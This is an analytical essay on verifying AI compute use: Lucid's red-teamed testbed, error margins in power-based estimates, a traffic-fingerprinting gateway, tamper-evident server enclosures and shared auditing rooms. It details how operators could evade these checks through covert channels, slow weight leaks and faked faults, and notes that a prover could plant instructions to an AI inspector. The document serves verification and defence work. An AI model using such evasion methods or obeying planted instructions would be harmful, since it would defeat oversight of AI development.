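In mid-2026 Lucid Computing announced a testbed inside a government-funded European research institute that runs clusters for work within its own country. The institute has agreed to host verification equipment in the path of live jobs. A red team under the institute's authority will attack that equipment, whereas in most experiments so far the people who designed a check also designed the attempts to fool it. The results will be public whether or not the equipment withstands the attacks.

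Neither Lucid nor Amodo, which describes the project alongside its own, names the institute, its country or the government that funds it. It's also unclear how far the work has got. Amodo wrote some time after 28 July 2026 that Lucid was "currently operating" the testbed. Lucid says it is both building and operating the testbed, but it also says the project is just starting and lists prototypes of two central devices among the project's final outputs. The complete system probably wasn't running at that point.

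Lucid allows 18 months for the project and gives no start date. If the work began in mid-2026, it would finish around the end of 2027. Web searches in early December 2026 found no results from the project and no reports of a delay.

### Two servers and three claims

Lucid is starting with two servers, each with eight H100s. The three claims concern where the computing runs, how the institute uses it, and which model the servers have loaded. Lucid calls these its best guess at the claims most worth attacking and invites AI companies, governments and security researchers to suggest others.

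Each test cycle starts with a claim. The claim determines which mechanisms Lucid combines, what evidence may leave the building and what the red team tries to break. Several kinds of evidence could support the same claim. For example, a verifier might use power patterns, network measurements, attestation or recomputation to check how the chips are used. Lucid wants to find out which combinations withstand an attack and what they cost.

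The live jobs should make the results more useful than those from a test on a mostly idle GPU, such as Kimpson's. The institute's users will presumably submit jobs that nobody designed for the experiment, and some will crash or behave oddly. If the equipment mistakes these jobs for cheating, Lucid will find out early.

### From a job description to a receipt

Suppose the institute claims that one of the servers ran inference with an approved model all day Monday. Some details of this example are guesses, because Lucid has not yet published its file formats. It plans to do so by the end of the project.

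The institute starts by signing a Verifiable Job Manifest, a machine-readable description of the job. The manifest might list the server, the hours, a hash of the model's weights, the expected amount of computation and a limit on outgoing traffic. If the institute signs the manifest before the job starts, it can't later change the description to fit the measurements.

The server then has to start in a known condition. Lucid is building an FPGA-based management controller on a plug-in card that follows the DC-SCM industry standard. The card starts before the server's main processors and checks the firmware of the other components. It also gives the server an identity that a location check can refer to, and signs the power readings. A signature shows that a reading came from this card and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the sensor measured all of the current.

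Next, the server's processor and GPUs attest to the software and the model in their protected areas. If the operator has loaded a different model there, its hash won't match the manifest. With attacks such as TEE.fail, GPU jobs could still run outside the protected area, so something else has to account for the rest of the machine's activity on Monday.

Part of that evidence comes from the network, where a programmable network card and a traffic shaper restrict what enters and leaves, and record measurements of the traffic but not its contents. They also assign inference requests to servers at random, presumably so that the operator can't steer a particular request to a machine it has prepared. With only two servers, a request would still reach the prepared one half the time, so the testbed can't show how well this works in a large cluster.

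All of this evidence goes to the Assurance Node, a computer inside the cluster that compares it with the manifest and applies the agreed policy. If the institute declares in the manifest that the GPUs will do 58% of the work they are capable of, and the power readings imply 60%, the difference is small enough to ignore. At 75%, the GPUs would have done 29% more work than declared, and the node should report a failure.

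The node then issues a receipt, which it links to the previous one:

h(n) = H(r(n), h(n − 1))

Here r(n) is the content of receipt number n, H is a hash function, and h(n) is the hash that goes into the next receipt. If someone changes Monday's receipt, every later hash changes too. This protects the record only if the verifier already holds one of the later hashes. Otherwise, an operator who controlled the node could rebuild the whole chain. The verifier should also expect receipts on a fixed schedule, because an operator could omit the most recent ones without breaking any links.

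### What the verifier doesn't see

Lucid describes its approach as structured transparency, in which the parties decide in advance who may learn which facts, when, and how they may use them. The verifier in the example would learn that Monday's job passed, but wouldn't receive the model's weights, the training data or the customers' questions.

Lucid says the system never copies or keeps the full traffic. This should make it easier for a host to accept, but an auditor who later distrusted a receipt couldn't ask for the original data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (Cankaya et al., 2026) proposes a scheme that would allow such a request, and describes its output as raw evidence that somebody still has to check for correctness and compliance. Lucid's node does much of that checking on site and sends out a conclusion.

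Lucid also plans to develop recomputation and have red teams attack it in its partners' clusters. That would need a different setup from the first configuration, because somebody would have to store the original prompts and answers.

The verifier also has to trust the node. Lucid uses several overlapping protections so that the failure of one doesn't defeat the whole system, but an attacker who took over the node might be able to sign a clean receipt regardless of what the instruments had recorded. If the node attached the signed readings to each receipt, the verifier could repeat the comparison, but the host would lose some privacy.

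A rival state would have further doubts, because the evidence depends on attestation by NVIDIA's chips and on a card that Lucid designed. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* avoids this dependence. Lucid's design may better suit a company that wants to convince its own government.

### Lucid builds and the institute attacks

Lucid builds the system and repairs whatever the red team breaks. The institute writes the test plan, and Lucid doesn't review it in advance. If Lucid knew the plan, it could strengthen the parts the team planned to attack and neglect the others, perhaps without meaning to. Lucid does know the broad areas the plan covers, which include firmware, attestation, power readings, network routes, side channels and physical tampering.

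The two sides will agree on a publication protocol before testing begins, and it will require them to publish negative results. Agreeing before anyone knows the results will make the commitment harder to back out of. Lucid has a commercial reason to prefer good results. According to Nexithon Technologies, Lucid plans to spend part of its November 2026 funding on first deployments with AI laboratories, data-centre operators and public bodies, all of which might hesitate after a bad result.

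The institute hosts the equipment, operates the cluster and attacks the system. This makes the test more realistic in one respect, since the red team will work for an operator who can open the servers without time pressure. But an attack that damaged a server or stopped a week's jobs would harm the institute's users, so the team may avoid some attacks that a hostile state would try. The published test plan should therefore list any attacks the institute ruled out.

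Lucid says the system will have faced a competent team "paid to break it", and Amodo describes the team as government-funded. If the government pays the team directly, Lucid can't threaten the team's income. Neither company explains who will decide whether the system has met its targets.

Even if results are "published either way", publication may be delayed. Manufacturers usually want time to fix a flaw before anyone describes it, and NVIDIA asked the *GPUHammer* team to wait about seven months. With a similar delay, a flaw found after the eleventh month would become public only after the project ended.

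Repairs also complicate the results. If the team breaks something in month 16 and Lucid fixes it in month 17, the team has hardly any time left to attack the new version. The final report would be easier to interpret if it gave separate results for each version and said how long the team spent attacking it.

### What a 10% error could hide

Lucid has four acceptance targets. Its estimates of computation from power use must be within 10% of H100 benchmarks. The system must detect network traffic above approved thresholds and unauthorised changes in the GPUs' location. Lucid must also fix every vulnerability found in testing that is rated high or critical.

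Measured simply as a share of the chips, 10% is the work of 1.6 GPUs in a cluster of 16, or 10,000 in a cluster of 100,000. An H100 can do about 10^15 16-bit operations a second, and might average 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would do about 10^25 operations in a month, while 1.6 would take about 500 years. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk.

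This calculation ignores the fact that the estimate can be wrong in either direction. Suppose the operator declares an amount of work D, and the cluster really does an amount T. An honest operator's reading could come out 10% too high, so the verifier has to accept anything up to 1.1 × D. A dishonest operator's reading could come out 10% too low, at 0.9 × T. The operator passes if

0.9 × T ≤ 1.1 × D, or T ≤ 1.22 × D

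It could therefore hide work equal to 22% of what it declared, which is 18% of the total. In a fully used cluster that is nearly three GPUs out of 16, or about 18,000 out of 100,000.

On the other hand, some errors cancel out. If each GPU's reading were typically wrong by 10%, independently of the others, the percentage error in the total would shrink with the square root of the number of GPUs. It would be 2.5% for 16 GPUs and about 0.03% for 100,000, equivalent to the work of about 32 GPUs. The same target could therefore leave room for either 32 or 18,000 hidden GPUs, depending on the assumptions.

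Which figure is more realistic depends on what causes the errors. Differences between individual chips and sensors would largely cancel out, but a wrong assumption about the energy used per operation would affect every GPU running the same job, and the operator chooses the job. On A100s, Kimpson and colleagues found much more variation in energy per operation than between cards. If H100s behave similarly, most of the error will be the kind an operator can exploit, and the higher figures will be more realistic.

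Lucid will measure the estimator's error against benchmarks, which are known jobs, but a cheat can look for jobs that make the estimate as wrong as possible. The estimator could therefore pass its benchmarks and still miss a schedule like the one Kimpson and colleagues built to hide work on an A100. Lucid's other evidence might help, for example if the attested software could use only one number format.

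Lucid doesn't specify the period over which the 10% applies. If it applies to a whole day, an operator could run every GPU at full power for 2.4 hours without exceeding it. If the verifier also checked every minute, the operator would have to spread the hidden work thinly. Training one large model across many servers would create traffic that the network cards might record. But modern models also learn from their own attempts at tasks, which separate servers can generate in spare moments. To prevent this, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests checks that account for more than 95% of a cluster's computation, which would leave at most half as much room for hidden work as Lucid's target.

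### The limits that Lucid concedes

Lucid says that the system isn't ready for use under a treaty, and that nobody has worked out how to extend it from two servers to a hundred thousand chips. Even if the two servers ran for a year without a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 0.4% per server per day, at 95% confidence. At that rate, inspectors of a 100,000-GPU cluster, which has 12,500 servers of this size, would face about 50 false alarms a day. Larger clusters also have more cables, more suppliers, and more staff who could make a mistake during installation.

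Undeclared computers remain outside the system, as they do for *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO*, however accurate the power estimate becomes.

Lucid also expects to measure and limit side channels, not to eliminate them. An operator could slowly send secrets out by hiding them in permitted traffic. Suppose outgoing traffic is limited to a megabyte a second and the operator can hide its own data in 1% of that. Sending out a terabyte of weights would take about three years, but a small model of 16 gigabytes would take less than three weeks. The system could still meet its network target during the leak, because traffic would never exceed the limit.

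### Would meeting the targets show that the claims hold?

The four targets don't correspond neatly to the three claims.

| Claim | Targets that bear on it | How the claim could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| Where the computing runs | Detect an unauthorised change in the GPUs' location | Someone moves a GPU during what looks like routine maintenance |
| How the chips are used | Estimate computing to within 10%; detect traffic above the thresholds | Training replaces the same amount of declared inference inside one server |
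| Which model the servers have loaded | None directly; fix serious vulnerabilities | The operator attests to one model and runs another, using a flaw that the team missed |

Location has the clearest target, but Lucid gives no number of trials or time limit, and a system that caught one move might miss the next. Moving a server 100 metres changes the round-trip time of a light signal by less than a microsecond, so timing a reply over an ordinary network wouldn't reveal the move. The system would have to detect the loss of power or a change in the hardware, and both can happen during legitimate repairs. MATS lists how location proofs can fail among the open questions for Lucid's own research fellows.

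Meeting the targets for use would not verify a claim such as "this cluster ran only inference". A power estimate shows how much work the GPUs did, not what kind. If an operator swapped six hours of inference for a similar amount of training, the estimate might still be accurate. The network target might not help either, because eight GPUs in one server can exchange their results over NVLink without using the network card. The red team may well try this, but Lucid could meet both targets even if the team succeeded. A better target would be a detection rate for hidden training, together with a false-alarm rate on the institute's ordinary jobs.

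For the identity of the model, the target depends entirely on the rule about vulnerabilities, which counts only flaws that the team finds, so a weak team would make the target easier to meet. The severity ratings are also a poor fit. Under version 3.1 of CVSS, a common scoring system, a flaw that gives complete control of a component to anyone with physical access scores 6.8 out of 10. This is a medium rating unless the attack also spreads to other components, so Lucid could leave the flaw in place and still meet the target. CVSS gives such flaws lower scores because most organisations lock their server rooms, but here the operator has physical access. A manufacturer that considers physical attacks outside its responsibility might not register the flaw at all, and Lucid can't repair flaws inside an NVIDIA chip.

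Blind trials would test the claims more directly. On days chosen at random, the red team would make one of the claims false, and someone who saw only the receipts would try to identify those days. As in the Sunnyvale example, showing a detection rate above 90% would take 29 detections in a row. Testing all three claims would take 87 days with a false claim and perhaps as many without, or about six months. That would fit the schedule if Lucid finished the equipment within the first year.

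Those numbers would apply only to the attacks the team had tried, and a good team would change its methods after each failure. The team should record how much time and money each successful attack took and what equipment it damaged. An attack that takes one engineer an afternoon would make the claim worthless against almost any operator, but one that needs a specialist laboratory for each server might be impractical across 12,500 servers.

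## Devices designed but not yet tried in a working data centre

Lucid's European project plans to run real jobs through its devices, but two other designs don't seem to have found a data centre to host them. The Secure Gateway Device would fingerprint all the traffic entering and leaving a cluster, and a tamper-evident enclosure would show whether anyone had opened a server. One server would be enough for a first test of either design, if the server's owner accepted the risks.

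### What the gateway does to a packet

The gateway is the central device in the traffic-fingerprinting proposal by Cankaya and colleagues. It would sit where a cluster connects to the outside world, just after the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic. A large data centre would probably need many gateways, perhaps one for every few thousand chips.

A tap that recorded only hashes of packets' contents would leave the operator some ways to send hidden messages. Every packet also has a header with delivery information, and the sender can choose parts of it freely. For example, a computer picks a port number for each new connection. If it used port 5000 to mean 0 and port 5001 to mean 1, a thousand connections a second would carry about 10 megabytes a day.

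The gateway therefore does four things to outgoing traffic:

1. It replaces the header fields that the sender could have chosen with random numbers, and keeps a table so that replies still reach the right computer.
2. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could also carry a message.
3. It computes a hash of the contents of each group of packets.
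4. It sends the hashes, and nothing else, to the verifier over a separate fibre.

The operator keeps the original data and a record of which answers went into which hash. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and two answers are 120 and 70 tokens long. The first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash covers the remaining 40. If the verifier challenges the first hash, the operator must send both prompts and both answers to a secure checking facility, which reruns the work and confirms that it gives the same hash.

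Larger groups also better protect the operator's privacy. Nobody can work backwards from a hash to the data, but someone can guess the data and check whether its hash matches. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could try all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary. With 100 packets per hash, there would be far too many combinations to try.

### Why the two sides don't need to share a trusted chip

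A rival state is unlikely to trust a chip that the other side has supplied, and inspecting the chip may not reassure it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes how researchers hid a malicious change in a chip by altering the trace chemicals in its silicon. They added no circuits, so the change would be hard to find even with an electron microscope. In the gateway, each side relies on its own processors and uses passive fibre splitters to monitor the other side's processors.

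The verifier's processor computes the hashes. A splitter copies the processor's output to the operator, who has the original traffic and can recompute every hash to confirm that the processor sent nothing else. The processor might still signal to the verifier through its timing or subtle changes in the light. To prevent this, the operator adds a device that reads the hashes and resends them on a new beam. That device could alter the hashes, so another splitter copies its output back to the verifier's processor for comparison.

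A splitter can be as simple as two fused glass fibres, which both sides can inspect under a microscope. Optical isolators, which pass light in only one direction, allow each side to watch without being able to interfere.

The random numbers in the headers pose a similar problem, because a party that chose them could hide a message in them. A fixed rule for choosing them would prevent this, but attackers can hijack connections whose numbers they can predict. The two sides therefore generate the numbers jointly. The operator picks a number a and the verifier picks b. Each sends the other a commitment, which fixes its choice without revealing it, and then both reveal their numbers. The gateway uses

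r = a ⊕ b

The symbol ⊕ means comparing the numbers bit by bit and writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If a is 1011 and b is 0110, then r is 1101. As long as at least one side chose its number at random, r is random. Neither side can adjust its number after seeing the other's. The two sides prepare these numbers in bulk so that they don't delay the traffic, and the gateway uses them in strict order so that both sides can check that it used the right ones.

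Both sides still have to trust the physical installation, because a hidden radio or an untapped cable would let data bypass the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues leave the building's security to others.

### How many records should the verifier check?

The formula given earlier for recomputation applies here too: if a fraction f of the records is false, n random checks catch at least one with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n. To reach a chosen chance of detection c, the verifier therefore needs

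n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − f)

To estimate storage, Cankaya and colleagues assume a cluster of 100,000 GPUs that generates 200 million tokens a second, with each token in its own 200-byte packet. If each hash covers 100 packets, or 20 kilobytes, the cluster produces about 173 billion hashes a day.

The operator now wants to send out a terabyte of secretly trained weights disguised as ordinary answers. This takes 50 million false records. If the operator sends them all in one day, f is 50 million divided by 173 billion, or about 0.00029. For a 90% chance of catching at least one, the verifier needs

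n = ln(0.1) / ln(0.99971) ≈ 8,000 checks

Spreading the leak over a month would still leave the operator with about a 90% chance of being detected. The fraction f would be 30 times smaller, but a verifier making 8,000 checks a day would make 240,000 over the month. Sending less data would make detection much less likely. A 10-gigabyte model needs only 500,000 false records, and the same daily checks would detect the leak about 2% of the time.

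A check may involve more work than it seems, because 100 consecutive packets on a busy link could come from 100 different answers. 8,000 checks might therefore mean rerunning parts of 800,000 answers. If answers average 500 tokens, that is still only about one in every 43,000 answers the cluster generates in a day.

The calculation assumes that:

- the operator commits to every record before the verifier chooses, and can't predict the choice;
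- the taps capture all the traffic;
- checking a false record always exposes it; and
- honest records always pass.

The gateway is designed to satisfy the first assumption, and whether the second holds depends on the installation. The third is the weakest. If the checking facility recognised only half of the false records, the verifier would need twice as many checks, and if the operator could make false records that always passed, no number of checks would detect them.

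The operator may be able to do that by exploiting rounding differences, as described earlier for recomputation. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that current methods of rerunning AI work leave room to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. In the worst case, a fully used cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak 40 megabits a second this way, or a terabyte in under three days. Exact replay could prevent most of this leakage. An operator who instead faked hardware failures and encoded data in the point where each answer broke off could send only about a kilobit a day.

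The fourth assumption affects what happens after a failed check. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, an operator who can't produce data matching a hash fails outright, but a rerun that gives a different answer only starts an investigation.

### How close the gateway is to working hardware

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. They expect the parts to cost less than the labour, but don't say how many engineers they have in mind. Full deployment might also be cheap. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* puts the parts for taps around a 200,000-GPU data centre at $885,000, or roughly 0.01% of what the facility cost. This estimate allows for 100 times as much traffic as customers' requests alone would produce, but excludes engineering, installation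 and guards.

The gateway exists only as a design and a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second, but most of its components exist already. Stock exchanges use FPGA-based taps to record trades, and researchers have reprogrammed a network switch to rewrite headers on a 100-gigabit link. Nobody has yet built the FPGA version of that header-rewriting device, which a treaty would probably require.

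Even the simulation's speed would be enough to carry the answers from one eight-GPU server, which come to about 26 megabits a second when each GPU generates 2,000 tokens a second. It would be much too slow for loading models, since a terabyte would take more than two days.

Hashing traffic is harder on faster links. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes bench tests on a 400-gigabit link, in which a 32-core server hashed traffic from a second machine. The server could keep up using two fast methods, SipHash and AES-GMAC, when packets were 1,500 bytes or more, but no method kept up when they were 512 bytes or less. The gateway's packets would be about 200 bytes if each carried one token, which is within the range where no method kept up. A specialised network processor did no better, reaching only 162 gigabits a second.

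The two fast methods may also be unsuitable for the gateway, because they are designed to resist only people who don't have the secret key, and the operator would need that key to recompute the hashes. The verifier could reveal each key after receiving the hashes, but the operator would then discover a leak only after it had happened. BLAKE3, which needs no key, kept up only with 9,000-byte packets. Amodo Design concludes that some verification plans will probably need FPGAs or custom chips, and intends to test an FPGA next. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one mid-range FPGA could use about 13% of its logic to hash more than 400 gigabits a second with SHA-3, which also needs no key.

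### An enclosure that shows whether anyone has opened a server

Fingerprinting traffic wouldn't reveal that an operator had tampered with the inside of a server, for example to mount the TEE.fail attack. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes adding a small processor to monitor what each AI chip does, and an enclosure to protect both from tampering.

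The enclosure could be tamper-evident, so that an inspector can tell if someone has opened it, or tamper-responsive, so that opening it destroys the chip. Petrie and Aarne think the tamper-evident kind is enough for verification, because a prover that wants to cheat in secret must avoid leaving evidence. This kind is also simpler to build, since it probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism.

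The simplest tamper-evident server enclosure would use numbered seals and cameras, as nuclear inspectors do. A more advanced one would have a mesh of fine wires in its walls. The server would derive a secret key from the mesh's electrical properties and use it to sign its reports. Cutting the mesh would change those properties, so the server could no longer produce valid signatures.

Someone may learn to defeat any particular seal, as attackers reportedly did with some Cold War designs. Defeating the seals on thousands of servers without a mistake would be harder. The sampling formula applies here too. If an operator has opened 1% of its servers, an inspector who examines 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one that was opened. If the inspector recognises only half of the broken seals, the chance falls to 78%.

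### Cooling and repairs

Such enclosures already protect the small processors that banks use to store encryption keys, but AI chips produce far more heat. An NVIDIA B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and the enclosure has to let that heat out without leaving an opening for a probe. For air-cooled servers, Petrie and Aarne suggest blowing the air through metal foam, which leaves no straight path to the inside. In liquid-cooled servers, the coolant could circulate entirely within the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall. A barrier between the chip and its cooler would have to be very thin and conduct heat very well.

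Repairs may be the harder problem. Ideally nobody would open the enclosure once it was closed, but GPUs fail often. Cankaya and colleagues use data from one of Meta's training runs to estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a server with eight GPUs would have a failure about every 260 days, and a rack with 72 GPUs about every 29 days. If every failure permanently disabled a GPU and nobody could replace it, only about 59% of the GPUs would still work after three years. That figure is too pessimistic, because a restart fixes some failures, but it shows why an operator would object to a permanently sealed rack.

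Petrie and Aarne suggest installing spare GPUs or agreeing on a procedure for supervised repairs. Spares are expensive, and a dishonest operator could use a repair to hide tampering. A smaller enclosure would need opening less often but would have to fit each type of hardware more closely. A larger one would be quicker to develop, but an attacker who got through it would reach more chips.

### Two to ten person-years

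Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods to AI servers would take 2 to 10 person-years and produce something ready to deploy within one to three years. The work would start with a study of how data centres guard and maintain their hardware, and end with a red team attacking the design and staff testing whether they could work with it. All of these steps require a data centre to host them. The main uncertainties they list include how often AI chips need maintenance and how far operators could reduce it.

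No test results from an enclosure for AI servers seem to be public. A company called TamperSec is developing one, and jonathan h posted a job notice for an engineer to design and prototype its tamper-detection layers. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* mentions TamperSec's work but still lists tamper-evident enclosures that can be mass-produced as an open research problem.

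An older prototype for ordinary computers, described in *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021), sends a radio signal around the inside of the case and raises an alarm if the response changes. In a server, fans, moving air and changing temperatures might also disturb the signal. Petrie and Aarne also note that tests of a radio-based prototype used only metal probes, so an attacker might try a plastic one.

### What each site trial would need

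The hours in this table are rough estimates, since neither group of designers gives any. They cover one eight-GPU server for each design.

| | Secure Gateway Device | Tamper-evident enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Delay and rewrite live traffic; record it unencrypted; disconnect every other link | Alter the case and airflow; install cameras; let a red team open and possibly ruin the server |
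| Downtime | 16 hours: 4 to install, 8 for deliberate faults, 4 to remove | 20 hours: 8 to fit, 8 for two practice repairs, 4 to remove |
| Instruments | Optical power meter, bit-error tester, packet recorders with precise clocks | Temperature and airflow sensors, logs of GPU speed, a microscope for the seals |
| Failure | Data crosses without a hash, or a hidden message gets out faster than the agreed limit | The red team opens and recloses the server without leaving evidence, or heat slows the GPUs |

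Cankaya and colleagues think an inference server, the gateway device and a second server for checking would be enough for a representative demonstration. Two teams should supply the processors, one as the operator and one as the verifier, because a demonstration with a single team wouldn't test whether the design works between parties that distrust each other. The first runs could use invented prompts to avoid putting customers' data at risk.

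Tests of the splitters would need to measure the rate of bit errors as well as the light lost. Mission Critical's *Optical Taps and Data Analytics* explains that a tap can also distort a signal's timing, which shows up only in the error rate. Ordinary connectors add to the loss, by 0.25 to 0.6 decibels each in examples from the fibre manufacturer Corning, so a link that works on a bench may fail in a building with more connectors.

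The red team would get a test file and try to send it out through the gateway. Before the trial, everyone should agree on a data-rate limit, such as one kilobit a second, and on how many records the verifier may check. The trial should also count as a failure if the gateway drops customers' connections more often than the network did without it.

The enclosure trial would have to last longer, because seals age and metal expands and contracts as servers heat up and cool down. One server running for 90 days would probably have no hardware failures, so the staff would need to practise repairs on working parts. Ten servers would have three or four real failures in that time, which would be a better test of the repair procedure. The design would also fail if normal use or a supervised repair left marks that inspectors mistook for tampering, because a large data centre would then have false alarms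 every day.

### Could the devices make a data centre less secure?

Operators might object that every added device gives attackers another target, especially if a rival built it. The gateway would handle decrypted customer data, and the enclosure might contain electronics next to the AI chips. No operator seems to have published this objection, but the designers raise it. Petrie and Aarne accept that the operator must be able to rule out hidden surveillance, remote control and deliberate flaws.

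The gateway's designers respond by proposing to keep the device simple and let the operator watch everything it sends. Cankaya argues that a tap's logic can be simple enough for people to inspect physically. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* adds that someone who took complete control of a tap would still need a way to get the data out, and the operator receives a copy of the only permitted output. A malicious device could still leak data one bit at a time by deliberately producing wrong results, so the two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

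Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the monitoring processor's design so that outsiders could compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Another option is to run the same checks on processors from three manufacturers and accept the majority result. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that using more manufacturers may increase the risk that one sabotages the system. An enclosure with only seals and a passive mesh would avoid most of these worries.

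Operators might also benefit from the equipment. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by FAR.AI, defines verifiability as an operator's or user's ability to make claims about a data centre that third parties can check. A customer worried about data theft might pay for verifiability.

The designers' reply is fairly convincing about secret messages from the gateway to the verifier, but less convincing about reliability. Cankaya estimates that a group of 256 GPUs can earn $100,000 a day, so a failed gateway could cost its operator about $4,000 an hour. Cankaya expects that taps can be as reliable as the network they join, but has no measurements from a working installation. The network equipment maker Cisco warns that high-speed optical parts in AI clusters are especially vulnerable to dust, heat and mechanical stress. An installer has to unplug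 and handle these parts. At the same rate, 16 hours of downtime on one eight-GPU server would cost only about $2,100, so a small trial would be a cheap way to test reliability.

Watching the gateway's output also wouldn't protect the data that the operator has to keep for later challenges. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would generate up to 1,260 petabytes of this data a year, which would fit on about €22.5 million worth of hard drives. Better packaging and compression could shrink the archive considerably, but it would still contain every answer the cluster had sent to a customer, including ones the operator would otherwise have deleted. Deleting records sooner would reduce the harm from a break-in but give the verifier less time to challenge them.

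## A checking facility shared by rival states

For an archive of everything a cluster has sent out to be useful to a verifier, somebody must be able to examine samples of it. A company might accept its own government as the examiner. Rival states would find it harder to agree on an examiner, because the verifier will want to rerun the work on computers it trusts, and the prover won't want those computers near its model weights. Researchers have proposed using a single data centre that both sides trust, or guarded rooms inside each data centre under inspection, but nobody seems to have built either.

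### One shared data centre or many guarded rooms

The idea of a shared data centre comes from Scher and Thiergart's 2024 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. All parties would have to trust the facility to rerun sensitive work without leaking it. The prover would keep a register of what its chips did, and the verifier would have some of the entries rerun at the facility. The prover would then argue that its unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden training run.

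For example, 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million GPU-hours in a 30-day month. If the verified register covers 95% of them, 360,000 are unaccounted for. At 40% of an H100's top speed, those hours are enough for about 5 × 10^23 operations, a twentieth of the 10^25 operations above which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

A neutral country would be an obvious site, since neither rival would control the guards or the power supply. But both would have to send their model weights and their customers' data abroad, to a building that intelligence services would want to get into. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order", and they want its development to start early. They also argue that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that isn't ready.

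*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya's working paper, puts the checking in a room inside the prover's own data centre. The room would hold at least three small clusters, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The clusters would differ in hardware, software and supply chain. The room would be air-gapped, with only a few controlled links to the outside, and might need just three server racks.

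With this arrangement the data stays on site, but there are more places to guard. If each room had an independent 1% chance of a leak each year, a country with 100 rooms would have a 63% chance of at least one leak a year. A single shared data centre with the same 1% risk would leak far less often, though one leak could expose every developer on both sides. Cankaya does not settle how many rooms would be best.

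### One answer's route through a room

Suppose the prover's cluster answers a customer's question in March, and the verifier decides in June to check it. In March a network tap recorded hashes of the traffic, and the prover kept the text and a manifest showing which hashes belong to which answer. The tap didn't attach the time, because the last digits of a timestamp could hide a message. Each side noted when the hashes arrived instead. The check then goes as follows:

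1. The verifier sends its choice of hashes into the room over a one-way fibre. The sending end has a laser but no receiver, and the other end has a receiver but no laser. The prover monitors the fibre for any light travelling backwards.
2. The prover enters the question, the answer and the conditions needed for an exact rerun, such as the batch size. All three clusters receive the same data.
3. In each cluster, a small and simple computer called the instructor confirms that the data matches the hashes from March.
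4. The instructor passes the question, but not the answer, to a powerful machine called the executor, which reruns the model. The instructor then compares the result with the prover's answer. An executor that someone had tampered with couldn't just repeat the expected answer, because it never receives it.
5. Software checks whether the model was on the approved list and whether anyone used it for a banned purpose.
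6. The clusters compare verdicts. If all of them agree, the result leaves on a fibre, and both sides get a copy. The prover's equipment resends the light on the way out, as it does with the gateway's hashes.

If the check finds no violation, the verifier learns little more than that those hashes passed. The prover may also have labelled them, so the verifier might know that they came from an answer and not a file download. The verifier never receives the question, the answer or the weights. If the check finds a violation, the result could just be a list of the suspicious hashes.

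The prover learns which records the verifier chose and sees everything that leaves the room. It would probably also know how the screening software works, because Cankaya suggests that the instructor run only code that both sides have signed. This knowledge gives the prover a limited advantage, because it committed to its records in March and the verifier can check them again years later with better software if the prover still has them.

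The screening in step 5 is the least settled part. Checking a model against a list is simple, but deciding whether an answer helped with fraud takes judgement. Cankaya expects AI systems to do some of this work, and a dishonest prover could plant instructions to the AI inspector in the text it inspects.

### Clusters that share a flaw

Cankaya reports that nuclear researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Like the gateway, the room instead lets each side rely on its own equipment. But this works only if the clusters don't have a common weakness, so they can't share too many parts or too much code. Few companies make chips that can run a frontier model, so three separate supply chains may be hard to find.

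Splitting each cluster into an instructor and an executor makes this easier. The instructor only compares data and passes it on, so its owner could keep it simple enough to prove mathematically that it works as intended. The executor can then be an ordinary AI server that nobody fully trusts.

A prover might still get around the blind rerun by hiding the false answer inside the question, in a form that an executor with a planted flaw would recognise. If all three clusters used the same model of GPU, a single flaw could be enough. The prover could also build a copy of the room and practise its attack in secret. Cankaya replies that to cheat unnoticed, a state has to defeat every layer of protection at once, on every attempt.

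### What could leak to the verifier

Cankaya thinks it is realistic to keep hidden signals from the prover's servers below a few kilobits a second, but not to eliminate them. At one kilobit a second, leaking a terabyte of secretly trained weights would take about 250 years. The same leak from the auditing room would be disastrous, because the verifier's cluster handles the prover's secrets there and a 256-bit encryption key would leak in a quarter of a second. Cankaya warns that even a few bits could matter.

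A computer can send a message out of the room along its power cable by alternating between heavy and light workloads. Filters can block such signals, but manufacturers make the best ones in small numbers and assemble and test them mostly by hand. The prover also controls the building's power supply and might use it to disturb its rival's cluster. Cankaya lists the power supply as an unsolved problem, along with how each side could securely install its equipment and how to feed data into the room. Some device has to turn the prover's records into light before the fibre splits, and both sides would need to accept that device.

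Like a malicious gateway, the verifier's cluster could leak information through deliberate faults. Each fault could leak more than one bit, because the cluster can choose which check to spoil. Suppose the room does 1,000 checks a day and the two sides tolerate one fault a day. The cluster can spoil any one check or none, which gives 1,001 possible signals, or about 10 bits. Leaking the key would take 26 days. If the room instead released one combined result each day, the cluster could send only one bit a day, and leaking the key would take more than eight months.

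### Telling a fault from cheating

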